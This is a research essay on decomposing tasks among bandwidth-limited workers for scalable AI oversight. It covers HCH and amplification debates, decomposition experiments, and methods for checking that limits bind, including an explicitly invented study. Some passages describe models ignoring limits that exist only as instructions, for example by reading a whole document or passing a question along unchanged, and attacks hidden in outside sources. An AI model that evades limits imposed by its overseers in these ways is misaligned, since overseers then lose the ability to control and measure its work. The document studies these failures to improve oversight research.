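Wei Dai objects that tight limits can stop workers from using knowledge they have but can't explain. A person who has learned French from thousands of sentences can translate a new one, but only by reading it and letting the translation come to mind. In Christiano's terms, the person has learned a function f from examples that they can run but not inspect. If no worker may read the whole sentence, nobody can run f on it. Adding workers with the same skill doesn't help, because they can't apply it either.

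Christiano accepts this argument and proposes splitting the task anyway. The translation will get worse, and with tight enough limits the workers may know no French and be able to say only that somebody should consult a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond to only the billion most common questions.

Losing French may not matter much, but understanding what somebody wants could depend on the same sort of knowledge. Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, worries that a system that learns only from small pieces will be too literal, with no common-sense grasp of language and no judgment of its own about what the user wants or needs. Putting a person at each node was attractive because people have these abilities.

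Christiano answers that a system can reacquire knowledge from outside. A tree that knows no French can study French texts or consult a translator, as long as it has a good policy for using what it finds. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* allows that a large enough tree could relearn common sense in the same way. But outside sources may contain attacks, so the tree has to weigh the benefit of each source against the risk. This moves the security problem without solving it, though Christiano hopes it will at least be separate from the problem of training the system.

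Christiano also had a more direct reply for skills such as seeing. Saunders quotes his account of three rounds of a game, inspired by Geoffrey Irving, in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. One says that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears. If the other disagrees, the first must support the claim with a simpler one, perhaps that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and took this as strong evidence that a tree of limited workers could classify images by following the same steps in reverse.

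The game is a good answer to the claim that nobody can break visual judgments into parts. But it lasted only three rounds, and only the judge was limited. The debaters had seen the whole image, so they knew that the ears were worth mentioning and where to find them. The experts in Ought's film-review experiment had the same advantage. Working up from pixels is much harder when nobody can see the whole image. In an image of 65,536 pixels, debaters who quarter the disputed area at each step reach one pixel in eight steps, but a tree of workers in which nobody can see the cat has to search the image for possible ears and for the possible parts of every other animal.

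Evan Hubinger, who wrote the complexity results about HCH, thought in an online discussion that a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive, meaning as capable as AI systems trained without such restrictions. He preferred to filter out dangerous inputs. The size of the tree matters less to this objection than whether the answers would be good enough to learn from, because in Iterated Distillation and Amplification a trained model replaces most of the tree and answers quickly. If other systems use human intuition freely, developers will have little reason to choose one that has to reconstruct it from pixels.

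### Running a program and finding one

Ought observed that even workers who each have very little time can run any program if they can use pointers and each performs one step of a universal Turing machine. They could also run an interpreter for Scheme, a programming language that passes data in a way similar to Ought's pointers.

These arguments hold even for absurdly small limits. Some universal Turing machines have only a few dozen rules, so a worker would need to recognise only a few dozen inputs, far fewer than Christiano's 10⁸. If this kind of universality were enough, a worker would never need more than one cell of tape and a card of rules. But such workers only follow rules, so someone else must supply the program, and for many hard questions nobody has one.

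Christiano's question about universality is therefore different. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work although people can't understand them. He defines *ascription universality*, which a question-answering system has, roughly, if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. A team following rules on a card can run a tumour-recognising program without knowing anything about tumours, so it can pass the computer scientist's test but fail Christiano's.

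In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano suggests that the missing program might be a small core of simple questions, each paired with a human response. A system that applied these responses often enough would produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. If people can reason universally at all, some such core exists, since it could include every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. Finding a small one seems to require a better understanding of intelligence. If the whole scheme works, Christiano thinks it is about equally likely to use a core that researchers understand or a messy one learned from people.

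A tighter limit therefore requires the tree's designer to supply more of the method. Workers who have a day each can look for a method themselves, but if they have only one cell of tape each, the designer has to provide all of it. Ought hoped that workers could take over some of the designer's work by examining the tree and planning its next steps, but it saw a possible bootstrapping problem. A tree that could reason about large computations could improve itself, but somebody may have to improve it before it can reason that way.

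### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) set the limit almost as low as it can go with language models. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out all the moves themselves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

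Each worker in Meyerson and colleagues' experiment made one move. The worker's prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the worker replied with the next move and the new position. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers.

Several workers attempted each move independently, and the program accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability p and all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

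1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose each vote is right 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of a perfect solution is practically zero. With a required lead of k = 2 votes it is 35%, and with k = 3 it is 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the system solved the puzzle without error. The lead required for a given reliability grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so in theory much longer tasks would need only slightly more votes per step.

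Meyerson and colleagues also discarded every reply that reached 750 tokens or broke the required format, and asked again. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding long answers selects lucky attempts, as in *s1*, but this helped Meyerson and colleagues because they only needed correct moves.

Voting helps only when the votes don't share the same mistakes. A few moves were much harder for the model than the rest, for no apparent reason, and one of them needed 18 rounds of voting. When the program accepted replies of up to 2,048 tokens and repaired their format, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding suspicious replies reduced these shared mistakes. If the model had been more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the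 right one, extra votes would have made that wrong answer more likely to win. Ten copies of Christiano would have the same problem, because they would all believe the same bad argument.

Meyerson and colleagues also calculated what would happen if each worker made m moves in a row instead of one. Two workers would then agree only if all m moves matched, so far more votes would be useless. In their formula, the expected cost rises in proportion to 1/p^(m−1), apart from small changes in k. If workers get 99% of moves right (p = 0.99), the formula puts the cost at 1.09 times the one-move cost for 10 moves per worker, 2.7 times for 100, and about 23,000 times for 1,000. The experiment did not test larger pieces, since every worker in the full run made one move.

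The formula leaves out the overhead of reading the strategy and the position, which every worker has to do. It therefore makes a worker with 100 moves exactly 100 times as expensive as a worker with one. Suppose this reading costs as much as nine moves. With k constant and 99% accuracy, the cost per move, in units of one move without reading, is as follows:

| Moves per worker | Reading and moving, per move | After allowing for failed matches |
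|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

With these invented numbers, pieces of about 25 moves take the least total work. Smaller pieces add overhead, while larger ones make it harder for answers to agree exactly, so the best limit lies in between. A voting rule that compared long answers move by move would reduce the work needed for larger pieces.

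The result is narrower evidence about decomposition than the number of steps suggests, because the prompt contained the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separate *execution* (following a plan) from *insight* (finding one), and they tested only execution. A short computer program can also solve the puzzle, so the single model's failure depended on its having no tools. Twenty disks can stand in about 3.5 billion legal positions, but a flawless run visits only about a million of them. A lookup table for those million positions would have one row for each move, so writing it would amount to solving the puzzle.

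Meyerson and colleagues have begun to extend the method to problems that come without a plan. In a preliminary version, some workers propose ways to split a task in two, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the smallest pieces. The researchers report promising results on multiplying long numbers, for which good ways of splitting are well known. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can split into such small steps, or for which finding the split would take too much computation.

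### How large a piece of text should be

The Towers of Hanoi suit tiny workers because the current position contains everything the next move depends on. A single part of a long text often lacks information that the worker reading it needs. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models texts of 128,000 tokens and varied how much each worker read, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. A manager model then combined the workers' answers.

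Their tasks included finding the value for a given key in a long list, finding the kth largest or smallest number, answering questions about a text, summarising a text, and naming a character whose name was missing from a script. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-70B, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measures differ between tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Tokens per worker | Workers | Key lookup | Number | Questions | Summary | Character |
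|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 128 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | 32 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 16,000 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 64,000 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 128,000 (whole text) | 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Looking up a key works well with any division, because one worker has the answer and the others have nothing to add. On the number, question and summary tasks, medium-sized pieces did best. When the task was to identify a missing character, the score fell from 0.18 to 0.04 as the pieces shrank, because the clues to who is speaking are spread over the whole script and a worker with 1,000 tokens sees too few of them to report anything useful.

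Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by three kinds of loss. Some information disappears because no worker sees two distant passages together, some because workers misread long pieces, and some because the manager combines the answers badly. They write the score, as a share of the ideal, as a product of three factors:

ρ = ρ_task × ρ_aggregator × ρ_model.

Smaller pieces raise the last factor but tend to lower the first. If ρ_task is low, even perfect workers and a perfect manager can't recover the answer from what the workers are allowed to report.

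The explanation doesn't account for every result in the table. Llama scored 0.56 when it answered questions from the whole text and 0.41 from two halves, though it should have scored lower on the whole text if it misreads longer texts more often. GPT-4o-mini's results fit the explanation better, since it scored 0.23 on the whole text and up to 0.42 on pieces.

The number task shows how much depends on the instructions. To find the second-smallest number in a list, each worker has to report the two smallest numbers in its piece, because reporting only the second-smallest could leave out the right answer. In Xu and colleagues' system, a separate planner model reads the original question and writes instructions for the workers and the manager. On this task and one of the question-answering tasks, its instructions worked better than asking each worker the original question. The planner has to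 understand the whole question, so it does the hard part of the decomposition, and the text limit doesn't apply to that part.

With pieces of 16,000 tokens, Llama scored 0.57 on the number task, while the stronger GPT-4o scored 0.33 on the whole list. Xu and colleagues also give a proof that, beyond some length, weak workers with small pieces always beat a strong model that reads everything. The proof assumes that the strong model's loss grows faster than linearly with length and that the loss per piece is bounded, which is already most of the conclusion. Xu and colleagues measure loss by the logarithm of the score, so the score shrinks exponentially when loss grows in proportion to length. On a long enough text, the weak workers may therefore win with a score that is also close to zero.

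In Xu and colleagues' test, overlapping neighbouring pieces by 1,000 tokens, which might have reduced what workers lost, made little difference to most scores. On questions with 16,000-token pieces, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.54. A small overlap helps when a sentence runs across a boundary, but it can't connect a remark at the beginning of a book with its consequence at the end.

The best size also depended on the model. For questions it was 32,000 tokens for GPT-4o-mini, 16,000 for Llama, and either 8,000 or 16,000 for Qwen2.5-72B. An experimenter can find a good size by trying each candidate on a few texts, but three may be too few. When Llama was tested on questions with three texts per size, 2,000 tokens did best, yet that size scored only 0.55 on the full set. Testing five texts per size correctly identified 16,000. All these models date from 2024, and a model that reads long texts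 more reliably would probably do best with larger pieces.

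## Checking that the limit binds, and reporting it

A limit that looks tight on paper may not change what workers do. An experimenter can find out with four checks:

1. One worker attempts the whole task under the per-node budget, and should fail.
2. One worker attempts it without the limit, and should succeed.
3. The software logs how often workers reach each limit.
4. The experimenter repeats the solo attempt and the tree at several budget sizes.

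The solo attempts come first because they are cheap, and a bad result on either may mean that the tree isn't worth building yet.

### One worker alone

The limited solo worker follows the same rules as the worker at the top of the tree, except that nobody answers its subquestions. Few workers always fail or always succeed, so "fail" means scoring close to chance and "succeed" means scoring close to the best anyone achieves.

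| Under the limit | Without the limit | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | The limit binds, and the tree's result is informative |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The limit is too loose, and a successful tree may be one worker's achievement |
| Fails | Fails | The task is too hard or too unclear for these workers, so a failed tree is no evidence against splitting |
| Succeeds | Fails | Extra material may be hurting the worker, or the limited worker may have another source for the answer |

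Relay probably had some cases of the third kind, since Ought doubted that every player could have solved the puzzles even without splitting them. Success on such a task would matter more than any other, because HCH is supposed to answer questions that none of its members could answer alone. The experimenter would need an independent way to check the answer, such as the one Project Euler's website provides.

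The unlimited worker is a strong baseline. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of factual web search, an agent that delegated to others was not consistently more accurate than a single agent with direct access to the search tools. The delegating agent often didn't learn that a search had failed, or which sources supported an answer.

A tree may also win because it does more work in total. Santos (2026) tested this in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, using 40 invented cases of cross-border value-added tax. Santos kept the subtasks, tools and model the same and varied the number of workers who shared the subtasks. One worker was right 72% of the time and five narrow workers 77%, while the two arrangements in between both reached 83%. Santos then gave a single agent as many tokens as one of the leading arrangements. The single agent scored 6.5 points lower than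 that arrangement, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Under a criterion fixed before the results were known, Santos therefore reported that a larger token budget could explain the gain.

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) shows how the two solo scores affect the reading of a result. Sandlund trained a small model to answer questions about long documents by reading chunks and starting fresh copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens of context. On a version of the OOLONG benchmark, it scored 0.470 out of 1 for documents of 320,000 tokens, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.479 with the whole document in view. Nearly matching GPT-5.4 is impressive for a small model, but GPT-5.4, the unlimited worker, scored less than half marks. The main comparison doesn't test one trained copy working alone within 8,000 tokens. With the longest documents, such a copy would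 surely have done little better than guessing, which scores 0.161. With the shortest, of 10,000 tokens, it could have read well over half the text, so the test would have been worth running.

An experimenter who changes the model also has to run the solo arms again, because the old solo scores are out of date. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who could consult an AI model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) repeated the idea with a stronger model and found no overall advantage for the groups that received help.

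### How QuALITY found questions that skimming can't answer

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) ran both solo checks on every question in *QuALITY*, a large multiple-choice reading test about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens. The question writers read each text in full and earned a bonus for every question that careful readers could answer but hurried readers could not.

In the timed check, a worker read the question and its four options for as long as they liked, then pressed a button to reveal the text. They had 40 seconds to skim it or search for keywords. The text then disappeared, and they had 5 more seconds to choose an answer. Five people did this for each question, and three to five others answered after reading the whole text with no time limit. Pang and colleagues put the questions that most timed workers got wrong in a subset called HARD, which contains 3,360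 of the 6,737 questions they kept.

| Readers | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | All | 25% |
| Timed, individually | All | 48.2% |
| Timed, individually | Easy ones planted as a check | 83.8% |
| Untimed, majority of three | All | 93.5% |
| Untimed, majority of three | HARD | 89.1% |

The planted questions had answers that a keyword search could find within the time limit. Without them, a low timed score might only mean that people weren't trying.

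The timed workers improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, even though the writers were paid to defeat them. A limit that binds at the start of a study may therefore bind less by the end, so a team that works together for weeks should repeat the limited solo check in its final week.

Five timed readers are also too few to classify a question reliably. If each reader has a 60% chance of answering correctly, there is a 32% chance that most of the five will get the question wrong and it will count as HARD. An experimenter who selects questions this way should measure the limited solo score again with new people. *ArbiGraph* (2026), which tests AI agents on networks of linked tasks, similarly runs 1,480 tasks individually to decide which ones to use, but takes its baselines from separate runs. It then compares the score on 18 linked tasks with the score expected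 if errors were independent. A tree needs the same comparison, because errors accumulate even if every handover works.

Readers thought that only 26% of HARD questions required a third of the text or more, and that 81% required at least a long paragraph or two. The other 19% depend on a sentence or two that is difficult to find in 40 seconds, so a tree could answer them just by searching thoroughly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used QuALITY for debates and left such questions out.

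A model arm should also be tested on the questions without the text. The best model that Pang and colleagues trained on the questions and options alone scored 43.3%, so the wording of the options must contain cues to the answer. People may not notice these cues. Michael and colleagues' judges chose between two options, and in 91% of debates they gave each option a probability between 45% and 55% before reading any arguments. Michael and colleagues also pointed out that the stories were probably in GPT-4's training data.

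### What the log shows, and why one budget size is not enough

A log of which workers reached a limit can mislead in both directions. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with a QuALITY text and, in some conditions, quotations and arguments for two possible answers. Most judges answered before the time ran out, with a median of 69 seconds for those who had only the text and under a minute for the others.

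The 90-second limit changed how the judges worked, even though the log shows that it stopped few of them. Nobody can read 5,000 words in 69 seconds, and judges who knew they had only 90 would not have started on page one. Conversely, a model may fill its context at every step and still get through the whole text, a little at a time.

Varying the budget gives better evidence of whether it binds. In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues tried 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference in accuracy. They thought even 120 seconds might be so short that people rushed as much as they did under the shorter limits, but in that case they would have expected the effect to vary more between workers.

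Other results on the same dataset suggest that the range was too narrow. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with each text, compared with Pang and colleagues' 45 seconds, but their four participants averaged 48.6%, almost exactly the earlier figure. With no time limit, individual readers in Pang and colleagues' study agreed with the final answer 91.2% of the time, though their own votes had helped to decide it. The studies used different people and questions, so the comparison is loose, but most of the improvement seems to come after five minutes. Someone who tested only 60, 90 and 120 seconds could therefore conclude that time doesn't matter, even though testing 2, 5, 10 and 30 minutes would probably show a steep rise. Each budget should be at least double the previous one, until the solo worker has enough for the whole task.

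### How a limit gives way without cheating

Participants can follow every rule and still escape the limit. Each of the usual ways leaves a sign in the data.

| What happens | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| The same person meets the task twice | People do better on a second visit to the same text, by more than practice on other texts explains |
| Notes grow until they hold the whole problem | Inherited text gets longer each turn, and a newcomer with only the final notes can answer the top question |
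| A worker opens a pointer piece by piece | The pieces one worker has opened add up to most of the source, though no single view exceeds the limit |
| Retries or hidden reasoning go uncounted | The provider bills for more calls or tokens than the log contains |
| A fast reader gets more text per minute | Solo scores under the limit vary widely, and the same people lead on every text |

Michael and colleagues let each judge handle only one question per story, to stop people from seeing a task twice. They limited each turn of a debate, but not the number of turns. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters at a time, so a round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story, and 56 rounds could have revealed all of it. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who wanted a high score should therefore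 have continued only when they expected another round to provide at least 0.05 bits of information.

It is hard to keep notes from growing because longer notes are often useful. *Lost in Delegation* considers giving the agent in charge the full record of every search, which would reduce the information lost between agents. But that agent's context would then contain the text that delegation was meant to keep out of it.

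An uncounted retry can raise a worker's score. When Santos deliberately made workers time out, the software restarted them, and a wide-scope worker then scored 16 points higher than it had with no fault, perhaps because the restart gave it a second attempt. A log that records only the final answer would not show the restart.

In the clearest case of a fast reader, one of Bowman and colleagues' five participants on QuALITY scored 89% with five minutes per text, while the other four averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues couldn't rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with this person they thought the cause was a talent for speed-reading. Reading 5,000 words in five minutes requires a pace of 1,000 words a minute, nearly five times that in the film-review example. They removed the participant from the results and acknowledged that this creates a selection effect. Experimenters could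 instead measure everyone's reading speed beforehand and set personal time limits, or limit the amount of text rather than the time.

Models can also ignore a limit that exists only as an instruction. Before training, several of the models Sandlund tried sometimes read the entire document in one context, even when their instructions gave a limit shorter than the document, and sometimes passed the original question unchanged to a copy. Both failures are easy to spot in a log, where the first appears as a top-level worker with no subquestions and the second as a subquestion identical to its parent. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the limit, but it built such large trees that a test of 100 questions cost over $300.

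### An invented study from start to finish

The study below and its numbers are invented. An experimenter wants to know whether people and language models can answer questions about a 5,000-word story when no worker reads more than a small part of it.

She commissions 50 new stories, so that none can have been in a model's training data, and three multiple-choice questions about each, with four options per question. Untimed readers confirm that every question has one right answer and requires more than a couple of sentences of context. Ten stories are for the pilot and 40 for the main study.

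A program cuts each story into 20 passages of 250 words (about 330 tokens) each. The top worker sends out five subquestions, each covering four passages. The five workers below it each send out four more, one per passage. The tree therefore has 1 + 5 + 20 = 26 nodes.

For human workers, she limits the amount of text. A worker may open one passage and read at most 400 words in all, including the question and any answers, which takes about two minutes. Subquestions can be up to 40 words long and answers up to 50. A 15-minute cut-off keeps abandoned nodes from holding up the tree, and she expects hardly anyone to reach it.

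For the model, she converts 400 words into tokens and allows 550 tokens in view at once. The model may take up to 20 turns at a node, generate 500 tokens per turn, and carry short notes from one turn to the next. She believes that the two arms now have the same limit.

In the pilot, five people and five model runs attempt each question alone under each condition. Everyone guesses once before seeing any text.

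| Solo worker | No text | Under the limit | Whole story | Passages opened under the limit (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 27% | 35% | 91% | 1 of 20 |
| Model, first version | 30% | 79% | 88% | 19 of 20 |
| Model, corrected | 30% | 37% | 88% | 1 of 20 |

The human limit binds, but the model's doesn't. The model's limit had seemed to bind because the model filled its 550 tokens on nearly every turn. But as the last column shows, the model had opened one passage after another and kept notes on each, which explains its score. The experimenter had limited the model's context rather than its bandwidth, which was the limit people had.

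She corrects this by letting a model worker open only one passage over the whole life of the node, like a human worker, and read at most 550 tokens in all. The program refuses any request for a second passage. She also replaces the limit of 500 generated tokens per turn with a limit of 1,000 for the whole node, which includes hidden reasoning and discarded attempts. When she repeats the pilot, the solo model's score falls to 37%.

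Next she tries larger allowances, raising the other limits in step. The solo model scores 43% with two passages, 55% with four and 71% with eight. She will run the main study with one, two and four passages per worker, leaving out eight because a tree would have little room to improve on the solo score. The unlimited model gets the whole story and can generate 26,000 tokens, as many as all 26 workers in the smallest-budget tree could use together. With fewer tokens, it might score lower than the tree only because the tree could generate more text.

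Before the main study, she also writes down how she will judge the result. If L is the limited solo score, U the unlimited solo score and T the tree's score, the tree closes a share

(T − L) / (U − L)

of the gap. Suppose the model tree scores 70% with one passage per worker and 76% with four, and the solo scores are the same as in the pilot. The first tree closes 33 of 51 points, or 65%, and the second closes 21 of 33, or 64%. The second tree has the better score, but splitting the work has achieved no more, because each worker could already do more alone.

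The human arm is expensive. If nobody may work on the same story twice, three questions with 26 nodes each require 78 people per story. The same 78 people can work on all 40 stories, doing one node in each, for a total of 3,120 nodes. At three minutes per node, that is 156 hours, or two hours per person. The solo arms need other people, since anyone who has worked on a story's tree has already seen part of the story. With a smaller budget, she would do better to use fewer stories than to let people return to the same one.

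### What to report

A reader who wants to judge or repeat such a study needs the following information.

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Each limit | Its size and unit, what counts towards it, what happens when a worker reaches it, and whether software or only an instruction enforces it |
| Workers | Skill and practice of the people, or the model version and settings; whom the experimenter excluded and why |
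| Task | Where the texts come from, when they became public, and how the experimenter chose the questions |
| Solo scores | With no material, under the limit, without the limit, and with as much total work as the tree |
| Log | How often workers reached each limit, the most source text any one worker opened, repeat visits, and retries |
| Budget sizes | Every size tried, including those in pilots, with the solo and tree scores at each |
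| Advance decisions | The main comparison and what result would count as failure |
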